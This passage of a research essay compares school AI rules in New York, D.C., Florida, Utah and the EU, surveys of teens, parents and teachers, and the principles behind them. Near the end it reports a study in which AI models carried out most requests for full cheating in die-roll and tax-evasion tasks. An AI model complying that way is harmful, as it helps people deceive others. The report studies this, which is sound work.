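| Monitoring students | Red | Physical surveillance red; activity on school devices yellow |
| Evaluating teachers | Not listed | Red |

OSSE reviewed AI policies from across the country before writing its own, so it may have borrowed the traffic light and some of the entries. But its rule on grading differs from New York's.

Elsewhere, rules often forbid leaving a grade entirely to AI. Palm Beach County, Florida, bars employees from "solely relying on AI" for decisions such as report card grades, graduation eligibility and discipline (Washington, 2026, *Palm Beach County schools adopt limits for artificial intelligence use*). Utah's 2026 law requires a state policy that stops educators from using generative AI to "independently" grade work or decide on placement, discipline, academic progression or eligibility for a program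 (Utah Code, 2026, *Model artificial intelligence use policy*). This is narrower than the ban on AI grading that Klein describes. Local policies must follow the state's. The law also requires the state board to encourage the use of AI to reduce educators' workload.

Suppose AI suggests a 78 for an essay, and the teacher reads the essay, agrees and enters 78. Palm Beach and Utah appear to allow this, though a Utah school would have to tell parents in writing that it uses generative AI for assessment. A D.C. school that adopted the model policy could allow it with safeguards. The California Department of Education's model policy requires notification and consent whenever AI plays a part in grading or feedback. New York's September wording forbids what this teacher did.

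A ban on relying "solely" on AI is easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. A teacher with 120 essays to return by Monday could glance at each suggested mark and approve it, and the decision would technically be the teacher's. New York's rule avoids that problem but is harder to enforce, because the gradebook doesn't show whether the teacher or the AI first proposed a mark.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

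The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, regulates AI grading instead of banning it. The Act classes AI systems in education as high-risk if their makers intend them for any of these purposes:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning students to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer how a student learns
- assessing what level of education a person should receive
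- monitoring students for forbidden behavior during tests

High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must manage risks, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Schools that use one must assign competent people to oversee it. A university in Lyon could therefore use software to mark entrance essays if it and the maker met these conditions, whereas a New York teacher may not use AI to grade a quiz.

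The duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment moved the starting date for high-risk uses in education from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review.

The EU AI Act forbids AI that infers people's emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm CMS notes that the Act's bans have been enforceable since February 2, 2025. A school may not, for example, use a camera system that infers from students' faces whether they are bored. Software that flags a student for looking at a second screen during an exam does not need to infer an emotion, so it would normally count as exam monitoring, which the Act classifies as high-risk but allows.

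European law also distinguishes preparation from judgment, and is more explicit about where preparation ends. The EU AI Act's article *Classification of high-risk AI systems* can exempt a system that only performs "a preparatory task to an assessment". The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which in EU law means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as performance or behavior. Software that sorts scanned essays by question might qualify, but the algebra list probably would not, because it predicts how each student will perform. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, these exemptions must be interpreted narrowly, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm.

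### How teachers describe the boundary

Teachers who set their own limits also tend to let AI start a piece of work and insist on finishing it themselves. For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers in spring 2025 from a large American district that then had no formal policy on AI in classrooms. A middle school teacher said that asking AI for a lesson plan and using it unread is "not okay". A high school social studies teacher was happy for AI to start a test or feedback, but said that teachers must edit the result and "grade the writing yourself".

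Two teachers let AI contribute to judgments that New York reserves for people. The middle school teacher sometimes pasted student work into AI for help with grading, after removing names and drawings. To prepare for special education meetings, another teacher entered students' test scores into Google's Gemini, also without names, and asked what strengths and weaknesses they showed. Removing names helped protect the students' privacy, but the teachers were still using AI to help assess them.

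One teacher planned to have an AI avatar present lessons during absences, so that the substitute would only have to press play. None of the headings in New York's scheme clearly covers this use, which is neither preparation nor a judgment about a child. LAUSD and UTLA's *Use of Technology to Support Instruction* (2025), an unsigned district counterproposal to the Los Angeles teachers' union, describes generative AI as a tool for educators to "plan for and deliver instruction" and says it is not intended to replace the union's members. Job security is a separate reason to limit what schools delegate, and it would remain even if AI taught well.

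The interviews show what some teachers do without a rule, but not how common those practices are. The district had adopted an AI platform for its teachers and encouraged them to experiment, and the participants volunteered, so teachers who avoid AI altogether are probably underrepresented.

### Do teachers have a double standard?

A substitute teacher told Dangol and colleagues that students occasionally notice him using ChatGPT and say, "You're cheating". The complaint has been stronger in New York since September, because a seventh-grade teacher may have AI draft a worksheet that students must complete without it.

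The best argument for letting teachers use AI where students may not is that a student's task exists to train the student, while a teacher's does not. A student writes an essay on the French Revolution to get better at history and writing, and loses that practice if AI writes it. A teacher writes a worksheet because the class needs one, and a good worksheet written by AI still meets that need. Teachers have long used answer keys and published lesson plans for the same reason.

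The reply justifies different rules for different tasks, like those of the middle school teacher in the interviews, who lets students use AI while they are developing a skill but not when they have to show that they have mastered it. It cannot justify a total ban, because students might also use AI for work that nobody is assessing, such as designing a poster for a school play. New York justifies its moratorium differently, saying that AI can interfere with human interaction and hands-on learning in the younger grades.

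It also does not give every teacher the same freedom. A first-year teacher learns to plan lessons partly by planning them. An experienced teacher in the study had a related worry about herself: "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?"

Teachers should be open about their use of AI even when they have different permissions from students. A student who has to report using a chatbot can fairly expect the same of the person marking the work. Chicago requires staff to cite or disclose their use of generative AI "as role models".

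The reply is weakest for feedback on writing, where it matters who writes the comments even if they are good. A teacher who reads thirty essays may learn that half the class confuses a cause with a trigger, and can adjust the next lesson. If AI writes the comments and the teacher only skims them, the teacher may miss this. The student, who was told to write without AI, may also have expected a person to read the essay, and could reasonably feel let down.

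The Illinois State Board of Education calls the interaction between teacher and student the centerpiece of teaching, but it still lists feedback among the things AI may assist with. There is a good case for allowing this. A student who gets comments the same evening can revise while the essay is still fresh, and a teacher with 120 students may otherwise take three weeks or write only two lines on each essay. How much students lose when AI comments instead of the teacher probably depends on the comment. They lose little when software corrects their commas, but a student who has made an argument needs to know whether it persuaded a reader.

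## Do parents, students and teachers draw the same lines?

Students, parents and the general public mostly accept students using AI to look things up and study, but not to do their assignments. Teachers are more skeptical of students' use. Opinion differs from the rules mainly on lesson planning and student data. New York City lets teachers plan lessons with AI, which only about half of American adults support. It also allows the use of AI to look for patterns in student data, although most parents oppose giving AI access to such data.

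Whether students may use AI, whether teachers may use it, and whether AI systems may hold student data are separate questions. A father might be happy for his daughter to practice algebra with a chatbot, and for her teacher to plan lessons with one, but object if the school gave her grades to the company that runs it.

### What teenagers find acceptable

Pew Research Center (2025), a polling organization, asked American 13- to 17-year-olds in autumn 2023 and again in autumn 2024 whether it's "acceptable for students to use ChatGPT for" each of three school tasks. The first survey had 1,453 participants, according to Pew's *About 1 in 5 U.S. teens who've heard of ChatGPT have used*, and the second had 1,391. Only teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT got the question.

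| Task | Acceptable, 2023 | Acceptable, 2024 | Not acceptable, 2024 | Not sure, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researching new topics | 69% | 68% | 12% | 19% |
| Solving math problems | 39% | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| Writing essays | 20% | 23% | 54% | 23% |

Most teenagers accept AI for research and reject it for essays, but they split evenly on math. They may be split because "solving math problems" can mean checking one step or copying out a page of answers. Views changed little between the two surveys, and the three-point rise for essays is within the margin of error.

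Among all teenagers, including those who had never heard of ChatGPT, the share who accepted using it to write essays rose from 14% to 18%. This happened mostly because more teenagers had heard of the chatbot and so were asked the question, rather than because they had become more permissive. The share who objected also rose, from 38% to 42%.

These answers are two years old, and no newer results are available for comparison. Pew surveyed teenagers again in autumn 2025, but the questions Pew Research Center (2026) has released cover how teenagers use chatbots, not which school uses they find acceptable. In that survey, 48% of all teenagers had used a chatbot to help research a topic for school, 43% to help solve a math problem and 35% to help edit their writing.

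The figure for math is well above the 29% of all teenagers who said a year earlier that using ChatGPT to solve math problems was acceptable. Norms may have loosened as use spread. But the 2025 question covered all chatbots and asked about "help", which is milder than having ChatGPT solve the problem. Some teenagers presumably also do things they consider wrong.

### Computing students in the Netherlands

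For *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues surveyed 410 computing students at 23 Dutch institutions: 86 at high schools, 203 at vocational colleges and 121 at research universities. In one open question, they asked students whether courses and exams should permit generative AI, and why.

Most of the 384 students who answered would allow AI under certain conditions. They wanted to use it to support their learning, but not in exams or for graded assignments. One college student would allow it in class for explanations and practice exercises, but not in exams, which are about "the student's knowledge and skills, not the AI". The second most common answer, at all three types of institution, was that AI should not be allowed. Some students would always allow it, mostly because they expect to use it at work.

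The researchers also asked which uses were ethical, and here the answers differed by type of institution.

| Use that students called ethical | High school | College | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI generates the whole assignment, and the student understands it before submitting it | 35% | 26% | 8% |
| AI generates small parts of the assignment | 65% | 59% | 43% |

Many of these students therefore do not think it is unethical to have AI write a small part of a program, even though most would keep AI out of graded work. A student can think a school should ban AI there because it keeps grades from measuring skill, without thinking it is wrong to use AI where the school allows it.

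The sample is not representative of Dutch students. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists and social media, and 319 of the 410 participants were men. Computing students may also be unusually comfortable with AI, which would make their support for keeping it out of exams more striking.

### Parents, teachers and the public on students' use

For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 pairs of American teenagers and parents from September 25 to October 9, 2025. They asked parents whether they would "be okay with" their own teenager using chatbots for each of eight purposes. For help with schoolwork, 58% said yes, 23% said no and 15% were unsure. More parents were okay with searching for information (79%), and far fewer were okay with emotional support (18%).

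The question parents were asked did not separate essays from math or research, so their answers can't show whether they draw the line where teenagers do. However, 64% of parents would let their teenager have a chatbot summarize an article, book or video, and a history teacher might well forbid that for assigned reading.

The general public accepts AI for practice more readily than for homework. PDK International, an association of educators, polled 1,005 American adults by telephone between June 21 and 30, 2025 (Hendron, 2025, *PDK Poll of the Public's Attitudes Toward the Public Schools*). Sixty percent supported AI for tutoring students and 54% supported it for practicing standardized tests, but only 38% supported students using it to prepare homework (PDK International, 2025, *CTE Programs, Student Belonging, School Safety, and Addressing Teacher Shortages are Priorities*).

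Teachers have a more negative view. Ipsos surveyed 545 teachers between April 27 and May 5, 2026, for its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026). It asked how well certain statements about students' use of AI matched their views, and the table shows the share who answered "extremely" or "very" well.

| Statement | Teachers |
|---|---|
| Students mostly turn to AI to get out of work | 55% |
| AI gets in the way of learning to think critically | 54% |
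| With AI, students can explore ideas more freely | 9% |
| Struggling students can catch up with the help of AI | 3% |

Teachers are a little less pessimistic than the low figures suggest, because another 31% said the statement about exploring ideas described their view "somewhat well". On critical thinking, teachers seem closer to the parents and students in RAND's survey than to the district leaders, who were much less worried.

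Ipsos found that 13% of teachers had redesigned assignments so that AI is allowed or expected, while 39% required more work by hand. Yet 78% agreed that schools should teach students to use AI responsibly. Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI but Worry About Impacts* (2026) found that parents of middle and high school students want this too. People can want schools to teach about AI without wanting it in assignments, so a poll that asks only about teaching will make them look more permissive than they are.

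### Teachers' own use

Rules treat lesson planning as one of the safest uses of AI, but the public is divided on it. *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds* (Prothero, 2025) reports that 49% of adults in the PDK poll supported teachers using AI to prepare lesson plans, down from 62% a year earlier. Some people may picture a teacher who hands out whatever the software produces, since a short poll question can't spell out conditions such as human review.

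In the Ipsos survey, 62% of teachers had used AI for their work. Of those, 69% had used it to make study guides, quizzes or other classroom materials, and 52% to plan lessons. Only 15% had used it for grading or written feedback, which is about 9% of all teachers surveyed. That is consistent with rules that reserve grading for people, though teachers may also avoid AI grading because they distrust the results, or may be reluctant to admit using it.

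An earlier survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, put overall AI use higher, at 85% of teachers in the 2024–25 school year, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). Ipsos asked only about help with teaching tasks, so teachers who used a chatbot only for personal tasks should have answered no.

Teachers value AI more for saving time than for improving their teaching. In the Ipsos survey, 69% of those who used it for work said it made them more productive, but only 32% of all teachers agreed it was making them better teachers. Voters may worry less about the lesson plans than about who decides that teachers should use AI. In The Century Foundation's August 2026 poll, *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools*, 81% of voters were concerned about teachers being pressured to use technology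 and AI tools that have not been proven to improve learning.

### Student data

Parents object more to AI systems holding student data than to their children using AI. Hendron reports that 68% of parents in the 2025 PDK poll opposed giving AI software access to student data, including grades, assessment results or other personal information. The margin of error for parents is larger than the 3.9 points for the full sample, but far too small to put the majority in doubt.

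Newer polls give even higher figures, but their wording makes it hard to disagree. *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), from the advocacy group National Parents Union, combines two polls of 3,055 parents in total, and 86% wanted to ban technology companies from "harvesting" children's data. The Century Foundation found that 84% of voters were worried about private companies collecting students' personal data and profiting from it. Someone could share that worry and still let a school use AI to spot which students need help with fractions, as long as the company could not sell the records.

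The PDK question is more informative because it describes an ordinary use in neutral words. If parents meant their answers literally, about two-thirds would object to New York's yellow category, which lets AI find patterns in student data if educators interpret them. Their opposition might soften if the question mentioned safeguards, such as removing names. Education Week (2026) reports that most parents in another survey wanted more protection for student privacy and more information about what AI companies collect and how they use it. A school could meet those demands without giving up the software.

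### The answers beside the rules

The table compares the survey answers with rules in New York City, in Washington, D.C., and at the Texas university that Chirikov studied. For the university, it counts only policies that mention the task. A dash marks a gap in the figures above.

| Task | Example of a rule | Students | Parents and public | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researching a topic | New York: yellow | 68% of teenagers accept it | 79% of parents accept searching for information | – |
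| Solving problems | Texas: 65% of policies ban it | 37% accept it for math; 36% do not | – | – |
| Writing essays | Texas: 79% of policies ban drafting or revising | 23% accept it; 54% do not | – | – |
| Schoolwork in general | Often up to the instructor | Most Dutch computing students accept it for learning, not for graded work | 58% of parents accept help; 38% of adults support use for homework | 55% see mostly a shortcut |
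| Emotional support | New York: counseling is red | 12% of teenagers have sought it | 58% of parents are not okay with it | – |
| Planning lessons | New York and D.C.: green | – | 49% of adults support it | 52% of those who use AI do this |
| Grading | New York: red; D.C.: yellow | – | – | 15% of those who use AI grade or give feedback with it |
| Analyzing student data | New York: yellow | – | 68% of parents oppose giving AI access | – |

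Rules and opinion match best on essays, where the teenagers mostly agree with a ban that would restrict them. The college instructors are stricter than the teenagers on math and other problem-solving, although they teach older students and harder problems. The match on grading is less certain than it looks, because the figure for teachers measures what they do, not what they approve of.

### How much could wording and news change the answers?

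Wording can move these results by 20 points or more. In 2025, 58% of parents were okay with their teenager getting "help with schoolwork" from a chatbot, while 38% of adults supported students using AI to prepare homework. The word "help" suggests that the student is still doing the work. Parents may also be more permissive than other adults, or more trusting of their own child than of students in general.

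The gap is wider on teaching about AI. Morning Consult found in July 2026 that 40% of parents thought schools should offer AI literacy as a required or elective course. In the National Parents Union polls from the same year, 85% wanted schools to teach AI safety. Hardly anyone opposes safety, and a lesson on it takes less time than a course. A school board could cite whichever figure supported its position.

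The National Parents Union also presents its results as proof that parents don't want bans. The figures it highlights are that 1% of parents want no screen time for learning and 11% want to ban screens from kindergarten to second grade. Neither is about AI. A mother could want her son to watch science videos in class and still want chatbots kept out of his school. When the group asked about AI, parents split 46% to 41% on whether it helps or hurts. (One of the two polls, National Parents Union's *Protected, Not Restricted* (2026), reached 1,527 public school parents between May 28 and June 1.)

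The Century Foundation's question on assignments is loaded in the other direction. The foundation found that 85% of voters were concerned about students using AI to complete assignments "without actually learning the material". The wording implies that the students learn nothing, so even someone who likes AI tutors could share the concern.

News may also move opinion, but the evidence for this is weaker than the PDK results suggest. Between 2024 and 2025, support for AI use fell by 13 points for lesson plans, 10 for test practice and 5 each for tutoring and homework. Jonathan Collins, a political scientist at Columbia University's Teachers College, told Prothero that every negative headline about AI can hurt public opinion of it. He also noted that many respondents chose "support" or "oppose" rather than "strongly support" or "strongly oppose", so their views could still change.

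However, PDK changed pollsters between the two years, which could explain some of the fall. The five-point drops could also be due to chance if the 2024 poll had a margin of error similar to the 2025 poll's. Teenagers' answers barely changed between Pew's 2023 and 2024 surveys, which used the same wording and panel. PDK and Pew also asked their questions about specific tasks before New York and Los Angeles restricted students' use of AI in September 2026, and the publicity may have changed some minds since.

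### Income, race, politics and personal use

Parents' views on chatbot help with schoolwork barely differ by income, but poorer teenagers rely on it more. McClain and colleagues found that 59% of parents earning under $30,000 a year were okay with such help, the same share as among those earning $75,000 or more. Yet 20% of teenagers in the poorest households did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in the richest group. A strict rule would therefore disrupt more of the poorer students' work. Lower-income parents were more open to emotional support from chatbots, with 30% okay with it, compared with 18% in the top income group.

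About six in ten Black and Hispanic teenagers had used chatbots for schoolwork, compared with about half of White teenagers. Similarly, 66% of Black, 60% of Hispanic and 54% of White parents were okay with this use, though not all of these differences are statistically significant. Parents differed more clearly over summaries, which 74% of Black parents accepted, compared with 62% of White and 60% of Hispanic parents.

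There is less evidence on differences between political parties. The Century Foundation found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to worry about companies profiting from student data, which fits the lack of partisan differences in state guidance. But 84% of voters shared this worry, which leaves little room for the parties to differ. Hendron breaks down the PDK answers on teacher pay by party, but not those on AI.

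People who are more familiar with AI tend to be more accepting of its use. In 2024, 79% of teenagers who had heard a lot about ChatGPT accepted using it for research, compared with 61% of those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork*. Dutch college and university students who often used AI for programming were less likely to think that it hinders learning to program. Familiarity may make people more accepting, but people who already approve of AI are also more likely to try it.

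More use does not reliably bring more approval, though. The Dutch high school students who used AI most for text worried more about relying on it too much. In a Gallup survey of Generation Z, roughly half used AI at least weekly, while enthusiasm was falling and skepticism rising (Walsh, 2026, *Frustration, Skepticism*). *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) found that young adults were the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

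Teenagers were more hopeful in autumn 2025, when 36% expected AI to affect them positively and 15% negatively. They have used it more since. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that four in five teenagers now use chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support. If they follow the young adults, their use could keep growing while their opinion of AI gets worse, and a school that took heavy use as consent would misjudge its students.

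## What principles explain where the lines fall?

Two principles explain most school AI rules. Students may not use AI to replace the thinking or practice that a task exists to produce, and a person must answer for any decision that could seriously affect a child. New York's moratorium and its ban on AI counseling, however, go further than these principles require.

### Six candidate principles

| Principle | What it predicts |
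|---|---|
| No substitution for learning | AI may not do the part of a task that students are supposed to practice, but it may do the rest |
| Honest authorship | Students may not present AI's work as their own, but may use it if they say so |
| A human answerable for high-stakes decisions | AI may prepare or advise, but a person decides on grades, discipline and placement, and can explain the decision |
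| Care from a person | People do the counseling, encouragement and personal feedback, even if AI could do them well |
| Maturity of the user | Younger students get less access than older ones, whatever the task |
| Distrust of vendors and data collection | Schools restrict products that collect student data or mainly benefit their makers, whatever the task |

Officials often give several of these reasons at once. *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), the New York City Mayor's Office's transcript of the event that announced the moratorium, contains four of the six. Chancellor Kamar Samuels said that no chatbot could replicate a child's "productive struggle" with a problem. Rita Joseph, a city council member, said that no algorithm could look a 9-year-old in the eye and say "I believe you can do ..." Mayor Zohran Mamdani compared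 AI to a stove, which a 16-year-old can use safely but a 6-year-old can't. He also said that AI companies exist to make a profit.

All four reasons support the same moratorium, so the speeches can't show which one mattered most. Cases where the principles predict different rules are more informative.

| Where the line falls | Principles that predict it | Principles that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Instructors ban AI drafting far more often than AI proofreading | Substitution, authorship | Vendors, maturity |
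| Beginning programmers face stricter rules than advanced ones | Substitution | Authorship, vendors |
| Teachers may plan lessons with AI but not grade with it | Human answerable, care, vendors | Substitution, authorship |
| Students with disabilities and English learners get exemptions | Substitution, authorship | Maturity, vendors |
| Younger students face stricter rules than older ones | Maturity, care, and partly substitution and vendors | Authorship, human answerable |

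### Drafting, editing and coding

Both substitution and authorship could explain the gap between drafting and proofreading in the Texas syllabi. In most essay assignments, writing the draft gives students the practice they need and also makes the essay their own. The two principles have different implications when a student hands in a chatbot's essay and discloses where it came from. The student has deceived nobody but has not practiced writing. A course that bans AI drafting would still reject the essay, so substitution explains the ban better. Authorship better explains disclosure rules, which would be pointless if the only worry were lost practice.

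The principle that students should write their own essays and the principle that they should do their own thinking also lead to different rules on help that leaves no AI text in the essay. Berkeley's law school forbids students to use AI for conceptualizing. A student who asks a chatbot for an argument and then writes every word can reasonably claim to be the author, but the chatbot has done some of the thinking.

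Whether AI proofreading counts as substitution depends on the course. In a grammar course or a class for people learning English, students learn by correcting sentences. An instructor who applied the substitution principle consistently would ban AI proofreading there and allow it in a history seminar. The published figures from Texas combine all courses, so they can't show whether instructors do this.

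The rules on coding make the principles easier to tell apart. Programmers routinely reuse other people's code, which may help explain why few of the Texas policies that mention coding ban AI for it. But authorship doesn't explain why the instructors in the *Editrail* study were stricter with beginners than with advanced students. Substitution does, because beginners still have to learn how to write a loop, while advanced students use loops to build something else. Maturity explains little of the difference, since the two groups may be only a year or two apart in age. It also doesn't explain why law students, who are adults, face some of the strictest rules.

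Exams don't fit neatly under any of the six principles. An exam mostly measures what students have already learned, and AI would spoil the measurement even if the student had learned everything and disclosed using it. A seventh principle, fair measurement, probably explains many bans that seem to be based on substitution. Of the two, only substitution is a reason to ban AI in ungraded work. Most of the Dutch computing students would allow AI for learning but not for graded assignments, which suggests that they care more about what a grade means than about losing practice.

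### Planning and grading

The concern about substitution hardly applies to staff, because their work is not assigned as practice. The line between lesson planning and grading fits the principle that a human must be answerable, since grades have higher stakes. It also fits the principle of care, because students may want a person to read their work. Distrust of data collection could explain the line too, because planning a lesson requires no student records.

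Comparing Washington, D.C. with New York City helps to separate these explanations. D.C.'s model policy lets teachers approve marks that AI suggests, with safeguards. If answerability were New York's only concern, it could do the same, so its outright ban must have some further reason. The city may want a person to do the reading for its own sake, or may doubt that teachers judge independently once they have seen a suggested mark.

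Distrust of data collection doesn't explain the rules for staff well. If it did, New York would forbid AI from looking for patterns in student data, which two-thirds of parents seem to oppose, but the city allows this with caution. Distrust better explains which products schools buy. New York said in September that it would remove or switch off the AI in more than 38 programs it had allowed, because they did not meet its new safety and oversight standards.

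### Disability, translation and age

Exemptions for students with disabilities are the hardest to explain by maturity or distrust of vendors. A seven-year-old with a disability is no older than her classmates, and an assistive tool may collect more sensitive data than a chatbot does. At the New York announcement, the mayor's education adviser, Ailish Brady, gave the example of students with severe cerebral palsy who write whole papers with eye-tracking software. These students are exempt from the city's new screen-time limits, even though the software uses a camera pointed at their faces.

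Eye tracking is an easy case under the substitution and authorship principles, because the student chooses every word. A harder case is a student with dyslexia who wants AI to turn rough notes into sentences. This removes an obstacle if the assignment is about the causes of a war, but it does the assignment for the student if the assignment is about writing sentences. The exemptions are also weaker evidence of what officials believe than they seem, because Mamdani said some exist to comply with state law.

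Different principles apply to translation depending on how it is used. New York lets staff and families talk through a translation app called "Hello!", which doesn't replace anyone's learning. Answerability explains why the city wants a qualified linguist to approve translations of critical messages, and substitution would explain a ban on AI translation in a Spanish class. Berkeley's ban on translating with AI fits substitution only if writing in English is part of what law students are there to practice.

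More principles could explain the line between younger and older students than any other line, so it is the weakest evidence for any one of them. Young children are still learning basic skills, need adults around them, can't easily judge a chatbot's answers, and have extra legal protection for their data. New York's rule suggests that maturity matters, because it draws the line by grade, whatever the task. An eighth grader who reads at college level gets the same rule as everyone else in the class. But a grade limit can also be a simple way to prevent substitution, because younger students spend most of the day on basic skills and a teacher can't check every use.

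### Which tasks would people delegate?

Similar preferences appear in research on tasks unrelated to school. For an early study, *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks, ranging from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house. American participants each rated one task and chose among four arrangements: a person works alone, a person leads and AI assists, AI leads and a person assists, or AI does everything.

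On average, people did not prefer full automation for any of the 100 tasks. They most often wanted a person to lead with AI's help. The best predictor of willingness to delegate was the belief that AI could do the task reliably, with a correlation of 0.52 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.59 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills or creativity.

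The results give little support to the idea that people keep high-stakes tasks for themselves. After correction for multiple tests, delegation did not correlate significantly with either the harm that failure would cause or the need to hold someone accountable. Care may explain one comparison better. Participants rated AI as nearly as capable of reading a bedtime story to their child as of scheduling an important business meeting (3.2 and 3.6 out of 5), and they rated the meeting as riskier. Yet they were less willing to delegate the story, which scored 1.8 on a scale from 1 (a person alone) to 4 (AI alone), than the meeting, which scored 3. Only about five people rated each task in each version of the survey, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

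AI has changed a lot since 2019. A newer survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked a related question about whole occupations, though it did not repeat the experiment. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, the 2,357 respondents accepted automation for about 30% of 940 occupations, and for 58% when they imagined AI that was better and cheaper than a person. Between 94% and 96% supported AI as a tool that helps people work.

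*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) separates objections based on performance, which fade as technology improves, from objections of principle, which don't. Most of the reasons behind school AI rules are objections of principle. A more accurate AI grader still wouldn't be a person who can answer to a family, and a more caring chatbot still wouldn't be a teacher. The problem of AI doing students' work for them even gets worse as the technology improves, because a chatbot that writes an excellent essay leaves the student less to do than one whose draft needs fixing.

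### Machines and moral decisions

Experiments on life-and-death decisions also support answerability. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, by Bigman and Gray, reports nine studies run several years before ChatGPT, with participants recruited online. In one, participants read about a child who would probably be paralyzed without a risky operation. Either a doctor or a computer decided to operate, and the child recovered fully. On a five-point scale, participants rated the permissibility of the doctor making this decision at 3.43 and of the computer making it at 2.71. The aversion to the computer deciding therefore can't just be a fear of bad results.

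People objected less when the machine only gave advice. Asked who should decide about an operation, 64 of 100 participants chose a doctor advised by a computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 4 chose the computer. The majority's choice is close to Palm Beach County's rule against relying solely on AI, while choosing the doctor alone is closer to New York's ban on AI grading.

Accuracy also mattered, but only when people could compare the doctor with the computer. If both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. If the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% did. When separate groups each judged a single decision-maker, a higher success rate made no significant difference. A school board may therefore give little weight to a grading product's accuracy if it considers the product alone, while a comparison with teachers' marks might change some minds.

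Exact replications of these studies are hard to find. The closest follow-up, Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 people. Participants distrusted advisers that judge actions only by their total benefit, and they expected AI advisers to reason this way. Limiting AI to advice may therefore not be enough to make people comfortable with it. A grade is much less serious than an operation, so people could be less averse to AI grading than these studies imply.

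### Delegation without trust, and trust without delegation

A person can trust a tool's accuracy and still refuse to delegate to it. A father may be sure that an app would read *Goodnight Moon* without a mistake and still want to read it himself. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants preferred language models' assessments of moral scenarios to those written by people, but were less likely to agree with a judgment if they believed a machine had produced it.

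People in schools also often delegate work to AI without trusting the result. A teacher might have AI write a quiz and then check every question. Under New York's rules, AI may draft a letter to parents, but a person must review it. The city forbids delegating grading to AI, even if a teacher has found a tool reliable for years.

A school might persuade a teacher to check an AI tool's quizzes less often by showing that the tool is accurate. The same evidence won't persuade a parent who wants a person to grade the essay, because the parent may already believe the tool is accurate.

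### Dishonesty, credit and blame

Delegating to AI can also make cheating easier. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people roll a die ten times and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to report for them.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
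|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were nearly the same. The vaguer the instruction, the more people cheated, presumably because they never had to say exactly what they wanted. A student who tells a chatbot to "make this essay better" is in a similar position to someone turning the dial, because the chatbot may well write a new essay without being asked to.

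When participants could write instructions in ordinary language, they did not ask a machine to cheat on the die rolls more often than they asked a person. But people carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% in a tax-evasion task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all well out of date, so current models may refuse more often or less. The finding is still a reason to keep a person involved in important decisions, since the person might refuse.

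Honest authorship is mainly a question of who gets the credit and the blame. Some ethicists argue that people who write with AI deserve full blame for the errors but only part of the credit for what is good. University rules already work like this, since students can lose marks for a chatbot's errors but are not supposed to gain any for its good writing. Nearly all of the 101 universities that Mehreen and colleagues studied hold students accountable for errors in AI output, and most call it dishonest to pass off AI content as one's own.

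The experimental evidence on this is indirect. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers followed the recommendations less often, and did worse work, when an evaluator who could affect their contract would see how much they relied on AI. They apparently expected reliance on AI to count against them, even in a job where it helped. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that people blame autonomous machines more than humans for identical harm. If the same were true of writing, some of the blame might shift from the student to the chatbot. But the cases differ, because a driverless car has no driver and a student still chooses what to hand in.

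### Does substitution reduce learning?

The substitution principle is also a claim about learning, and the evidence partly supports it. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) at Stanford judged that 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection on AI in education gave strong causal evidence. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reports that almost all of the more promising uses came with caveats. Students seem to learn more when AI explains material than when it produces work for them, but neither use consistently improves learning.

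Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one of the strongest trials supporting the principle, giving about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better on the practice problems but 17% worse on exams taken without it. A version that used teachers' guidance and withheld answers largely avoided this harm.

Ordinary schoolwork provides similar evidence. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million interactions with an online mathematics program before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with graph problems, which were harder to paste. After the release, older students spent less time on the easily pasted problems when unsupervised. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to these problems fell by about 25% relative to the graph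 problems. The researchers could not observe who used a chatbot, but it's hard to think of another reason why results would worsen on only one kind of problem.

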